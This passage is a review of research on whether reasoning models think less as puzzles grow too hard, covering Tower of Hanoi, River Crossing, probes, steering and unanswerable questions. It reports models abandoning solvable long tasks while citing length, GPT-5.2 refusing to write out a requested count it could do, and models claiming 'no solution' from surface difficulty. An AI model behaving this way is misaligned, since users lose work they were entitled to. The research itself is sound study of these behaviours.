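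Sonnet 4.5 has one of the lowest shares, although it is the model that made context anxiety well known. Giving up on a long list and wrapping up a long session may therefore be separate behaviors. The figure for o4-mini is hard to interpret because OpenAI hides the full traces, so the panel may have missed statements in them.

Igbinedion and colleagues say the models gave up on problems they had room to solve, since all the puzzles were well within the usual limits of 60,000 to 128,000 tokens. That is true if the list of moves is written once, but a model that works out the list in its trace and repeats it in its answer needs about 82,000 tokens for twelve disks. Some of the models' complaints about lack of space may therefore have been correct for the largest tower.

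They suggest that the models give up because they overestimate how many tokens the task requires. To test this, they asked each model after its run how many tokens its solution had needed. Runs with context anxiety overestimated by 24%, while runs without it underestimated by 19%. This is a real difference, but because the estimate came after the run, it may reflect what the model had just written about the task being too long, and it doesn't show what made the model stop.

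In the Tower of Hanoi data, wrong answers with context anxiety used more tokens than wrong answers without it. If giving up explained the decline in thinking, runs with context anxiety should have been shorter. This comparison could mislead, because those runs came disproportionately from larger towers and particular models. But correct answers with context anxiety also used 54% more tokens than those without it, in an analysis that controlled for the model and the number of disks. Models can apparently spend many tokens on concerns about length before they abandon a solution, or even while completing one.

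These data support part of Lawsen's account. Some models frequently give up on the Tower of Hanoi and cite length as the reason. The data don't show that giving up makes their traces shorter.

### Where the first wrong move comes

In the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues reply that running out of tokens can't explain their results. The models begin to fail at seven or eight disks, which require between about 100 and 250 moves, far fewer than the token budget allows. More importantly, the models make wrong moves early in their answers. For eight disks, the reply puts the first wrong move at about move 40 of 255, while another part of the appendix puts it at about 50.

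At 10 tokens per move, the model has written only 400 to 500 tokens of its list when it makes this first mistake, so a cap of 64,000 tokens can't be the cause. Saving space doesn't explain the mistake very well either. A model shortening its answer would probably write some correct moves and then stop or say that the pattern continues. It would have no obvious reason to move the wrong disk.

*BeyondBench* (2025) contains an independent example from a small Qwen model without a thinking mode. On a tower of seven disks, the model's first 22 moves are correct, but it then places disk 5 on top of disk 3. About 40 more moves follow, many of them impossible, and the answer ends at move 63 with the false statement that all the disks have reached the last peg. The mistake therefore occurred well before the answer stopped short of the 127 moves the solution requires.

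Long answers make mistakes more likely, even if the model never abbreviates. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and one error ruins the answer, it gets all T tokens right with probability p^T. For an answer of 10,000 tokens, about the length of the list for ten disks, a model with 99.99% accuracy per token would succeed about 37% of the time. Lawsen discusses this formula but rejects it as an account of the models' limits, because it assumes that models can't recognize and adapt to those limits.

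But random slips at a constant rate don't fit the Apple results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost perfectly solved towers of five disks, which take 31 moves. If we take that to mean 95% of the time, its chance of getting all 255 moves right on eight disks should be 0.95 to the power of 255/31, or about 66%. But its accuracy had collapsed by that size. The first wrong move also sometimes comes earlier on larger towers, before move 50 on twelve disks but after move 100 on ten. So the rate of mistakes per move must increase with the size of the tower.

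One possible reason is that the models work out less of the solution in advance. On a small tower, a model can write the whole list of moves in its trace, check it and copy it into the answer. If it leaves the list out of the trace on a larger tower, it has to produce every move for the first time in the answer, without checking. Abbreviating the trace could then lead to early mistakes in the answer, and both sides would be partly right. The Apple study doesn't test this, but it reports that on towers of eight or more disks, the non-thinking versions of the models sometimes got further before their first mistake than the thinking versions. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the thinking versions would do well if they wrote a little more.

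The format filter also leaves a gap in the data on wrong moves. Igbinedion and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 gave up on nearly all of the hardest towers, whereas Shojaee and colleagues describe the same models as writing lists with mistakes. Both can be true if the filter removed answers without a list, because the wrong moves would then come only from runs in which the model tried to write one. Shojaee and colleagues also don't explain which move counts as the first failure when a list is correct but stops early. If the data include such lists, some of the early "failures" may be correct lists that the model cut short.

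The reply is therefore a good answer to the claim that the models ran out of tokens, but a weaker one to the claim that they often abbreviated, because its evidence may leave out the abbreviated runs.

### Puzzles with short answers

Looking at hard puzzles with short answers is the easiest way to separate the effect of answer length from that of difficulty. River Crossing with three pairs takes 11 moves, or roughly 100 to 200 tokens, and Shojaee and colleagues report that the models typically make their first mistake at about move 4. Checker Jumping with four checkers of each colour takes 24 moves, and the models fail at that size too. Both answers are short enough to write out in full. Lawsen's objection to River Crossing concerns only the larger, unsolvable versions, so it doesn't apply to three pairs.

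This rules out answer length as a general explanation for the accuracy collapse. Even on the Tower of Hanoi, answer length explains only part of the collapse, because Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed at around eight disks when each request asked for only a few moves.

The evidence on thinking tokens is more mixed. Apple's River Crossing curves cover too few puzzle sizes after the collapse to show a reliable decline. Estermann and Wattenhofer's results on the Tents puzzle are better evidence, because o3-mini's traces got shorter on large grids even though the answers are short. So at least one model shows a decline that neither long answers nor a token cap can easily explain.

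Dellibarda Varela and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times on each solvable version of River Crossing, with between 2 and 100 pairs and boats for two to four people. The model succeeded least often on the hardest versions, which had four or five pairs and a boat for three, and it used more tokens on these than on any others. If it had been about to give up, its token use should have dropped.

The same model reliably solved the version with 100 pairs and a boat for four, without using many more tokens than on the easy versions. That solution takes up to 200 crossings, so at 10 tokens or more per crossing, the answer is nearly as long as the list of moves for a tower of eight disks. Since Gemini wrote out the crossings correctly, the length of the move list is a poor explanation for its failure at eight disks.

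## Models and tasks where failure comes with longer thinking

Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures on River Crossing are long, and several studies from 2026 found that wrong answers on other tasks also tend to come with longer traces than right ones. Whether this contradicts the thinking decline depends on which attempts a study compares.

### Right and wrong attempts at the same puzzle

In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) compared people with six open-weight reasoning models. Most of the data came from a 2025 study by de Varda and colleagues, who found that models tend to produce longer reasoning traces on problems that take people longer. Wang asked whether the long attempts usually end in a right or wrong answer.

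The main test used visual puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Wang measured the time people spent on an attempt and the thinking tokens a model used, and compared wrong attempts with right ones using a standard measure called Cohen's d:

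d = (mean log length of wrong attempts − mean log length of right attempts) ÷ standard deviation

A positive d means wrong attempts are longer than right ones. For the four models with at least 298 scored attempts (DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B, GLM-4.5-Air and gpt-oss-120b), d ranged from 1.47 to 3.13, which is a very large difference. For people, d was −0.10, which is almost no difference. With all the models pooled, a typical wrong attempt used about 2.2 times as many thinking tokens as a typical right one.

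As with o1-preview on the logic grids, some of this gap reflects the difference between easy and hard puzzles. Wang therefore fitted a regression that gives each puzzle its own baseline length and estimates how right and wrong attempts differ from it. This shrinks the gap a lot, but on the same puzzle the models' wrong attempts were still about 31% longer than their right ones, while people's wrong attempts were about 21% shorter.

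In a joint regression on people and models, the ratio of the length of right attempts to the length of wrong ones was about half as large for models as for people, a difference of −0.66 log units (95% confidence interval −0.81 to −0.50). Alternative versions of the regression gave differences between −0.66 and −0.94.

On these puzzles, people were the ones whose failures tended to be short. Wang suggests that people give up early on some attempts and persist with others. Their grid edits fit this, with a median of 16 edits in the fastest quarter of failed attempts and 79 in the slowest.

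Each model attempted each puzzle only once, which is an important limit on the result for the models. The regression compares one model's failure on a puzzle with another model's success, after adjusting for how much each model usually writes. If R1 solves a puzzle and QwQ fails it with a trace that is long even for QwQ, the puzzle may be harder for QwQ, which would explain both the length and the failure. Testing whether a single model writes more when it fails a puzzle than when it solves the same one would require running it on that puzzle many times.

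Wang repeated the analysis on two other tasks. The first, INTUIT, requires physical and social inferences from short stories. The results resembled those for the visual puzzles, with d between 0.59 and 1.42 for the six models and 0.07 for people. On the same problem, the models' wrong attempts were about 39% longer than their correct ones.

The other task, Cortes, tests reasoning about relations between pairs of things, and its results are mixed. The models' wrong attempts were again longer overall, with d between 0.82 and 1.96. But in a regression on the models alone, with a baseline for each problem, the right attempts were about 36% longer. When Wang fitted people and models together, the models' wrong attempts were again longer.

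The result flips because the two fits use different baselines. The joint fit gives each problem a single baseline for people and models, set mostly by the more than 13,000 human attempts rather than the 348 model attempts. If a problem slows the models more than it slows people, the shared baseline doesn't capture the difference, and the models' extra length can look like an effect of failing. The fit on the models alone is therefore the better guide to how models behave on a given problem, and it goes against the general pattern. It is still weak evidence, because each model made only five to eight errors on this task.

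When Wang compared visual-puzzle traces of similar length, the failed ones had more words such as "wait" and "hmm". On the relational task they had more repeated phrases. These words and phrases may make up some of the extra text in longer failed traces. DeepSeek-V3, a model without a separate reasoning trace, also wrote longer outputs when it got the relational task wrong (d = 1.41). A model can therefore write more when it is failing even without being trained to produce long traces.

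### Long wrong answers in mathematics, theory of mind and logic

Other researchers have sorted a model's attempts by length and checked how many are right. Their results mostly agree with Wang's, but in two of the studies a token cap may have caused part of the pattern.

In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave four models 150 competition problems from MATH-500, a standard maths test, and sampled three traces per problem from each model. They divided each model's 450 traces into ten equal groups by length.

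| Model | Accuracy in its best group | Accuracy in the longest group | Mean length of the longest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.3% | 44.4% | 4,525 words |
| R1-Distill-7B | 91.1% | 24.4% | 4,727 words |
| QwQ-32B | 93.3% | 73.3% | 7,074 words |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 100% | 84.4% | 8,898 words |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that an unusually long trace is a sign that the model is struggling in R1 and the small model trained on its output, but is more a matter of style in QwQ and Qwen3, which write long traces for nearly every problem.

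The token cap is another possible explanation. The paper reports a cap of 8,192 tokens per trace, and mathematical text often takes well over one token per word. At 1.8 tokens per word, the longest R1 traces would average almost exactly 8,192 tokens. Many of them may have hit the cap before reaching an answer, which would make them wrong however good the reasoning was. Qwen3's longest traces average more words than the cap allows tokens, so the cap can't have applied to them as described. The two models with a sharp drop in accuracy are the two whose longest traces fit under the cap, so the difference between models may partly reflect differences in how the experiment treated them.

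A similar doubt affects a study of theory of mind, the ability to infer what other people believe or want. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used HiToM, a test whose stories include deceptive characters and whose questions range from simple facts to beliefs about beliefs, nested up to four levels deep. R1's wrong answers clustered at responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, and long wrong answers became more common as the nesting got deeper.

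At four to five characters per token, the cluster lies at roughly 1,600 to 2,500 tokens. Gong and colleagues limited outputs to 2,048 tokens wherever a model allowed it, so R1's errors cluster about where the limit would have cut it off. In another experiment, they stopped a small Qwen model's thinking after at most 1,500 tokens and made it answer, which raised its score from 0.481 to 0.706. The earlier stop may have helped because the model had been running out of tokens before it could answer, though they take the gain as evidence that long thinking does harm on such tasks.

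They also varied the effort setting of OpenAI's o3. On HiToM, its score fell from 0.838 at the lowest effort to 0.693 at the highest. On the two easier tests in the study, the setting made almost no difference. Varying the effort is a more direct test because it changes the amount of thinking but not the questions. However, if the output limit also applied to o3, it would have cut off more runs at high effort.

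Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Beyond Accuracy* by counting runs that hit the limit separately from runs that finished with a wrong answer. They tested 25 models, including GPT-5 and o3, on CogniLoad. Each CogniLoad problem describes several people, updates their attributes through a series of conditional statements, and asks about one person's final state. The answer is short, so it adds little to the token count.

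Among runs that didn't hit the token cap, wrong answers had on average 1.23 times as many tokens as right ones. The cap can't have produced this modest difference, and including the runs that hit it would probably have made the difference larger. Harder problems may account for some of it, since the average isn't adjusted for difficulty.

Some models keep thinking until they reach the token limit. Kaiser and colleagues also ran 14 open models on the *ZebraLogic* grids, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a very small model trained on R1's output, hit the limit in 85.9% of its runs. Its traces on CogniLoad were highly repetitive, which Kaiser and colleagues measured by how much a standard compression program shrank them. Apple's researchers had found a decline in thinking in a much larger model from the same family. The tasks differ, but the contrast suggests that training on R1's output doesn't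 by itself make a model stop early when it is failing.

### Why failed traces can be longer while the average falls

Most of these studies compare right answers with wrong ones, either on the same problem or across a whole test. The Apple study compares averages over all attempts at different puzzle sizes, including some sizes at which every attempt fails. Both patterns can occur in the same data, as this table illustrates with invented numbers for a model that makes 100 attempts at each of two puzzle sizes.

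| Invented example | Right attempts | Wrong attempts | Average of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller puzzle | 60, averaging 10,000 tokens | 40, averaging 16,000 tokens | 12,400 tokens |
| Larger puzzle | none | 100, averaging 9,000 tokens | 9,000 tokens |

On the smaller puzzle, wrong attempts are 60% longer than right ones, as in Wang's results. On the larger puzzle, the model never succeeds, and its average attempt is more than a quarter shorter than on the smaller one, as in Apple's results. Pooling the two sizes doesn't reveal this drop either, because the 140 wrong attempts still average more tokens (11,000) than the 60 right ones (10,000). Kaiser and colleagues' ratio of 1.23 could therefore hide a decline in thinking on the hardest problems.

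In the example, if the wrong attempts had stayed at 16,000 tokens on the larger puzzle, the average would have risen from 12,400 to 16,000, because replacing successes with longer failures raises the average. We therefore need to explain why failed attempts get shorter as the puzzle grows, and by enough to outweigh this effect, since the average can't fall otherwise.

A growing share of abbreviated attempts would make failed traces shorter on a puzzle far beyond the model's reach than on one it sometimes solves. A general tendency to stop early whenever an attempt is going wrong would not produce this pattern, because it would also shorten the failures on the smaller puzzle.

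Comparisons within the same problem can't detect such a change, because they need both right and wrong attempts. The models' figure of 31% in Wang's comparison therefore comes only from puzzles that at least one model solved and at least one failed. This probably excludes many of the puzzles, since QwQ failed 380 of the 400 visual ones.

Wang's supplement also compares different puzzles with one another, which is closer to Apple's comparison. A straight-line fit puts traces for puzzles that no model solved at about 3.4 times the length of traces for puzzles that every model solved. So thinking got longer as the visual puzzles got harder, even though the models failed most of them.

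This is good evidence against a rule that models write less whenever a problem is too hard, but it doesn't rule out a decline on the very hardest puzzles. Wang's analysis measures difficulty by the share of attempts that succeed, which can't go below zero. Puzzles slightly beyond a model and puzzles far beyond it both have a success rate of zero, so they count as equally hard in the fitted line. If traces grew longer up to the limit of what the models can solve and then shrank, the line could still slope the same way. A separate measure of puzzle size, like the number of disks in the Tower of Hanoi, keeps increasing after the success rate has reached zero.

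R1 and QwQ-32B appear both in Wang's data and in the revised Apple study, so the same models can show both long failures and shrinking traces. The tasks may matter, since the visual puzzles require a grid that the model can write out in full, while the Tower of Hanoi requires a very long list of moves. But the two results could also come from different parts of a single curve relating thinking length to difficulty.

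### How thinking grows with size in later models

The best test of how general the decline is would be a set of newer models on puzzles that grow well beyond what they can solve. Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, measured thinking tokens against problem size for two later models, GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used three tasks with a yes-or-no answer:

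- **Majority:** does a list of n zeros and ones contain more ones than zeros?
- **Triplet matching:** do any two numbers in a list of n add up to a given target, in arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock?
- **Reachability:** in a network of n points joined by one-way links, is there a route from one given point to another?

The sizes ran from 5 to 101, with 500 problems at each size. The majority lists were split as evenly as possible. With 101 entries, the answer is "yes" for 51 ones and "no" for 50, so miscounting by one can change the answer.

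Tomlinson and colleagues chose these tasks because they can prove that larger problems require more thinking. Their proof uses a simplified model of how a language model produces a token. It cuts the text at an arbitrary point and lets only a fixed amount of information pass from before the cut to after it. This information consists of a short summary and a few individual tokens that the model can look up.

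If the model writes too few thinking tokens, there are two inputs that have different answers but pass exactly the same information across the cut at every step. The model must then give the same answer to both inputs, so it gets one wrong. To avoid this on every input, the number of thinking tokens must grow at least in proportion to n, written Ω(n). For reachability, it must grow in proportion to the number of links.

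On such a task, a model that wrote less and less as the problem grew would eventually have to fail on some inputs. We can't work out from the proof at what size this would happen, because it gives a rate of growth and not a number of tokens. Real models also seem to write much more than they need, so a trace could shrink considerably before it became too short for the task. With its hidden thinking turned off and its visible reasoning limited to 200 words, GPT-5.2 still solved triplet matching and reachability almost perfectly at size 101.

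| Model and task | Thinking tokens as size grows | Accuracy at the largest sizes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, all three tasks | rise roughly in proportion to size | nearly perfect |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, majority | rise to 8,000–9,000 | about 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, triplet matching | rise to 8,000–9,000, perhaps more slowly than size | beginning to fall |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reachability | rise, perhaps more slowly than size | no drop reported |

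GPT-5.2's results held at low, medium and high effort, but they are weak evidence about the thinking decline because the model still solved nearly every problem. Gemini's results on the majority task are more informative. Its thinking kept growing as its accuracy fell to about 75%, halfway between a perfect score and the 50% expected from guessing. Its thinking was also well below the model's maximum budget of 32,768 tokens.

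However, none of these curves reaches the point where accuracy collapses, which on a yes-or-no task means doing no better than guessing. Gemini, at 75%, may still be on the rising part of its curve. On Apple's puzzles and on Tents, thinking did keep falling past the point of failure, but those models were released by early 2025. The results for GPT-5.2 and Gemini don't show whether newer models still think less as problems approach failure.

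CogniLoad covers a wider range of sizes and many more models, but its main measure makes it hard to recover how token use changes with size. Kaiser and colleagues report correct answers per 1,000 generated tokens. In most models, this figure fell by roughly 70% to 90% as the number of statements rose from 20 to 250. It would have fallen by 92% if accuracy had stayed the same and token use had grown 12.5-fold, in proportion to the number of statements. A smaller fall means that token use grew more slowly than the number of statements, unless accuracy rose on the longer lists, which is unlikely.

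For a model whose efficiency fell by 80%, token use grew at most fivefold. It could have grown much less, because lower accuracy also reduces efficiency. For instance, if accuracy dropped from 90% to 18%, efficiency would fall by 80% with no change in token use.

Kaiser and colleagues considered whether models write relatively little on large problems because they give up early. Since wrong answers were longer, they conclude that giving up early can't be the only explanation. They are right not to rule it out, because, as the invented example shows, wrong answers can be longer on average even if a model cuts many of its attempts short on the largest problems.

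Token counts alone don't show whether a model has thought enough or stopped too soon, because they can level off in either case. Tomlinson and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 tasks that, according to their theory, need no extra thinking as they grow, such as finding the largest number in a list or checking whether two strings of bits are equal. Its thinking tokens levelled off, especially at lower effort settings, and its accuracy stayed nearly perfect. On the logic grids, o1-preview's thinking also levelled off, but its accuracy was falling.

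GPT-5.2 did combine low token use with poor accuracy in one experiment. Tomlinson and colleagues turned off its hidden thinking and asked it to solve the majority task step by step in its visible output, in some runs explicitly telling it to count one bit at a time. It often refused to write out the count or jumped straight to a total, which was frequently wrong. With hidden thinking turned on, it solved the same task almost perfectly, even at low effort.

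The model could therefore have done the task easily, and the full count would have taken only a few hundred tokens. Tomlinson and colleagues presume that OpenAI's training or prompting discourages the model from revealing its reasoning, and that the refusals are a by-product, but they didn't test this. Whatever the cause, the model wrote too little on a problem it could solve, so a short failed attempt doesn't necessarily mean the problem was too hard.

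## Judging that a problem is out of reach

One explanation for the shrinking traces is that the model recognizes a puzzle as too hard for it and stops. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues interpret the Apple results this way, writing that a model sharply cuts its output when it "implicitly detects that the task lies beyond its capabilities". This explanation combines three claims, any of which could be false, though it is easy to accept because people do abandon some puzzles early, as Wang found.

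The model's activations have to contain information, before the trace or early in it, about how hard the problem is or how likely the model is to solve it. That information has to affect when the model stops. Harder problems get longer traces up to some level of difficulty, so the effect would have to reverse at about the point where the model starts to fail, with greater difficulty then making the model stop sooner.

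### Difficulty in the activations

Researchers look for this kind of information with linear probes. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a model's activations, with the weights fitted to predict a property of the question, such as its difficulty. If the probe also predicts that property for questions not used in the fitting, the activations contain the information.

Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained probes to predict a question's difficulty from the activations of 60 models at the end of the prompt. For questions from a school maths competition, the difficulty ratings were based on human contestants' results, and the best probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with these ratings, where 1 would mean the same order. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the ratings were based on language models' success rates, and the best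 probe reached only 0.58.

They conclude that models represent how hard a problem is for people better than how hard it is for models. However, the two sets also contain different questions, and the grade-school problems may vary less in difficulty.

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by predicting both human difficulty and the model's own success rate on the same competition questions. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, the predictions' correlation with human difficulty was 0.83 or 0.84 at every effort setting. Their correlation with the model's own success rate was 0.58 at low effort, 0.50 at medium and 0.40 at high.

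The model's own success rate matters more here than general difficulty, because which problems are out of reach depends on the model. A probe that detects only general difficulty can't distinguish a hard question this model will solve from one it won't.

Lugoloobi and colleagues also tested how well a probe separates questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong. They measured this by AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. Between low and high effort, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64, while the model's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. A baseline that uses only the words of the question also fell, from 0.68 to 0.58, so the failures that remain at high effort are probably harder to predict by any method. A small neural network reading the same activations still reached 0.76, which suggests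 that they contain information the probe misses because it only takes a weighted sum of them.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It studies models that pass their text through the same layers several times, and tests whether activations early in the reasoning can predict if the answer will be right. Once question difficulty was taken into account, the activations added little to predictions across different questions, but they still helped to separate right from wrong attempts at the same question.

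Information about difficulty also does not seem unique to reasoning models. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) compared six reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families. On programming problems, probes at the end of the prompt showed no clear advantage for the reasoning models.

There is good evidence that models represent a problem's difficulty before they start solving it, and weaker evidence that they represent their own chance of success. Nearly all of this evidence comes from maths and programming questions, so a probe fitted to those may not work on a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

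### How difficulty moves the stopping point

The steering experiments by Sheng and colleagues are the most direct evidence that difficulty affects the stopping rule. They used maths questions with five difficulty levels. For each level from 2 to 5, they averaged the activations at the start of the trace and subtracted the level 1 average. The four differences pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means identical. The differences also got larger with the level, roughly in proportion to the extra thinking tokens.

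In these models, a harder question therefore moves the activations further along a single direction. As the first section described, artificially moving the activations in that direction lowers the closing marker's score and lengthens the trace.

Artificially shortening the traces generally lowered accuracy. A moderate push towards longer traces raised average accuracy over three maths tests by between about 0.5 and 2.4 percentage points, depending on the model. The largest single gain was for a 14-billion-parameter model on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, from 61.3% to 67.1%. A stronger push brought no further gains and sometimes lowered accuracy.

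This supports a link between difficulty and stopping, but the link is the opposite of what the quitting explanation requires. The traces got longer with each step up in level. If the effect reverses, it does so on problems harder than level 5, which the experiment did not include. Even without steering, the models solved between 83% and 96% of a standard sample of the questions it used.

Lugoloobi and Russell also steered a model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, along the direction their probe had found for difficulty. Pushing the activations towards "easy" shortened the output and raised accuracy on questions at every level of predicted difficulty. The output length changed in the same direction as in Sheng and colleagues' result, but part of the shortening may simply come from fewer repetitive loops. In Lugoloobi and Russell's main example, the unsteered model repeats a fragment of a word until it reaches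 its maximum length, and steering stops the repetition. Fewer such loops would shorten the average output even if the model judged questions the same way as before.

GPT-OSS-20B follows the same pattern without any steering. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that it wrote more when the probe predicted a lower chance of success, and that the effect was stronger at higher effort. They argue that output length follows how hard people find a question, rather than the model's own risk of failing. Their plots can't fully separate the two, because questions that are hard for people also tend to be hard for the model. Under either explanation, the model wasn't quitting on these questions, since it wrote the longest outputs for the ones it was most likely to fail.

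Huang and colleagues found a different influence on the closing marker, the model's confidence in its reasoning so far. When their search on solvable maths problems kept only the candidate traces to which the model gave the highest average probability, the marker was usually the top-ranked option by the time it appeared. If the same link between confidence and stopping holds on puzzles beyond the model's reach, low confidence should keep the trace going.

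*Stop Before You Fail* (2025) shows that predicted failure and stopping can be only weakly connected. According to the paper, a model's activations before it begins to reason carry signals of whether it will fail. Yet on hard questions, reasoning models frequently loop or accumulate errors until they run out of context. The paper proposes using those signals to end the reasoning from outside, which would be unnecessary if the models already used them well to decide when to stop.

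### Tokens per request in the Tower of Hanoi

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues report that token use changes direction near the point of failure. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro Tower of Hanoi puzzles with three to ten disks, with ten runs at each size. Each request described the current position and asked for a fixed number of further moves, and the next request continued from there. Each answer was short, so the model had no long list of moves to avoid writing.

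They warn that the total number of tokens for a run falls when the run ends early, so they prefer the average per request. This average also rose as the tower grew, then began to drop at about eight disks, where the model started to fail consistently.

Treating the average number of thinking tokens per request as independent of where a run fails assumes that every request in the run takes about the same amount of thinking. Suppose the first request takes 3,000 tokens and later ones take 5,000, because positions in the middle of the puzzle are harder to work with. A run that lasts ten requests averages 4,800 tokens per request, while one that fails on its first request averages 3,000. The average drops by more than a third even though the model uses the same number of thinking tokens for each position. These numbers are invented. Comparing only the first requests across tower sizes would show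 whether something like this happened.

In a second setup, two copies of the model took turns proposing the next moves and shared a record of the conversation. They did worse than the single model and started to struggle at only four disks, but unlike the single model, they kept using many tokens on large towers. In most of these runs, the copies made no illegal moves but moved disks back and forth without reaching the goal.

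Dellibarda Varela and colleagues' explanation is that the single model stops spending tokens once it considers the tower unsolvable, while the two copies continue because they consider it solvable. They suggest that heavy token use may signal the model's "belief that a solution is within reach".

Token counts are not enough to support this account. A run ends on an illegal move but not on a loop of legal ones, so the conversations would use many tokens in total whatever the copies believed. The account also requires the same model to judge the same tower hopeless when working alone and feasible when working with a partner, although it does worse with the partner. That is possible, but the experiment measures belief only through token counts. If a short trace is taken to show that the model has judged the puzzle hopeless, and a long one that it hasn't, no trace length could count against the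 theory.

Experimenters could fix this with an independent measure. They could ask the model for its chance of success before it starts, or estimate that chance with a probe, and then check whether attempts at the same tower have shorter traces when the estimate is low.

The River Crossing results have the same problem. Gemini used the most tokens on the versions it failed most often, which had four or five pairs and a boat for three. Five pairs is the most that a boat for three can take across. Gemini used fewer tokens on the much larger version with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which it solved easily.

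Dellibarda Varela and colleagues argue that puzzles at this edge are hard because they have few valid solutions, each of which requires precise planning. They compare this edge to the narrow zones where conventional search programs also struggle. The belief theory can account for the long traces by assuming that the model thought it could still succeed, but it can't predict whether a given hard puzzle will get a long trace or a short one.

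### Traces in which the model gives up openly

Some traces contain a plain statement that the model is giving up, which is better evidence than length alone. *TopoBench* (2026), a benchmark of topological puzzles, examined 900 traces by DeepSeek V3.2 and used another language model to label the failures. It found explicit statements of giving up in 464 of the 592 failed traces (78%).

These surrenders came after long attempts. Traces that ended in one averaged 42,425 tokens, compared with 34,632 for other failures and 21,801 for correct answers. Even the shortest, at 22,305 tokens, was longer than the average correct answer. Harder puzzles produced both more surrenders and longer traces, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of surrendering. Still, the length of the attempts suggests that this model didn't judge the puzzles hopeless early on.

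Even if models give up only late in their reasoning, they could still spend fewer thinking tokens on harder problems by giving up sooner on those. The *TopoBench* averages can't show whether this happens, because they combine puzzles of different difficulty.

*Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) has the same limit. It compares failed and correct runs on maths problems. Failed runs were longer on average for all seven models it lists, with 63,000 tokens against 24,700 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 82,400 against 43,800 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 23,100 against 16,300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These averages are evidence that models don't generally give up quickly, but they don't show whether failed runs get shorter as problems get harder.

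Some models keep going even when giving up would be reasonable. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) scrambled the text of maths problems and told the models how to reverse the scrambling. On one type of scrambling, a 7-billion-parameter Nemotron model wrote 27,000 tokens on average and got every problem wrong.

*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) tested models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. As the puzzles grew too hard for the models, the models almost never declined to answer, even when encouraged in the prompt to admit that a puzzle was too hard. This makes it less plausible that models generally recognize their limits, though it doesn't rule out shorter traces, since a model can stop thinking early and still guess.

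*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) provides the best example of larger problems leading models to something like giving up, though it has no token counts. It tested whether models could find stable arrangements of agents with given preferences, and included problems where no such arrangement exists. Some models rarely answered "no solution" at size 10 but did so far more often at size 30, apparently instead of working the problem out. When the prompt no longer offered that answer, most models' accuracy on the problems without a solution collapsed.

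These models answered "no solution" more often when a problem looked hard, without having detected that a solution was missing. This mechanism is cruder than estimating one's own abilities, but it could produce a decline in thinking just as well. A model that responds to surface signs of difficulty, such as a large number of disks, might think only briefly whether or not it could solve the puzzle.

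### Questions with a missing fact

If recognizing that a problem can't be solved made models stop, the effect should be clearest on unanswerable questions. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, made such questions by removing a necessary fact from maths problems. A question might ask how far a runner goes in a week without giving the length of each run. The table shows their results for 582 questions based on GSM8K. Token counts include both the trace and the answer.

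| Model | Tokens, complete question | Tokens, fact missing | Declined when a fact was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% |
| GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |

All four reasoning models wrote two to five times as much when the question had no answer, while GPT-4o wrote about the same amount. On 58 harder questions from MATH, o3-mini and R1 more than doubled their output.

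The models' reasoning usually included doubts about whether the question had an answer. Fan and colleagues split the traces into steps and had GPT-4o check each step for such doubts, which appeared in 95.5% of R1's traces, on average at about the second step. R1 then revisited the question, tried assumptions about what the user meant, and usually answered anyway. When R1 was asked for the value of formulas with undefined variables, every trace contained doubts, but it declined to answer only 6% of the time and wrote 4,757 tokens on average.

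*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also concludes that reasoning models can detect that a question is unanswerable but don't act on this in their answers.

These results are hard to reconcile with the quitting explanation because they involve the same models. R1 and o3-mini both wrote less on Apple's larger puzzles, and o3-mini showed the clearest fall of any model. Yet o3-mini wrote almost four times as much on questions with a missing fact as on complete ones. If the models generally stopped once a solution looked impossible, their outputs on the incomplete questions would have been shorter.

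Models could still think less about puzzles that are too large, even if they don't when a question is missing a fact. When a fact is missing, the model can keep guessing what the user meant, and each guess gives it a new small problem to solve. The outputs on those questions were also only a few thousand tokens long, so stopping early would have saved little work. A twelve-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, by contrast, has a known method but takes thousands of tedious moves, so a model can easily describe the method and leave out the moves. If models do respond to problems that are too hard for them, the response probably depends on the kind of difficulty.

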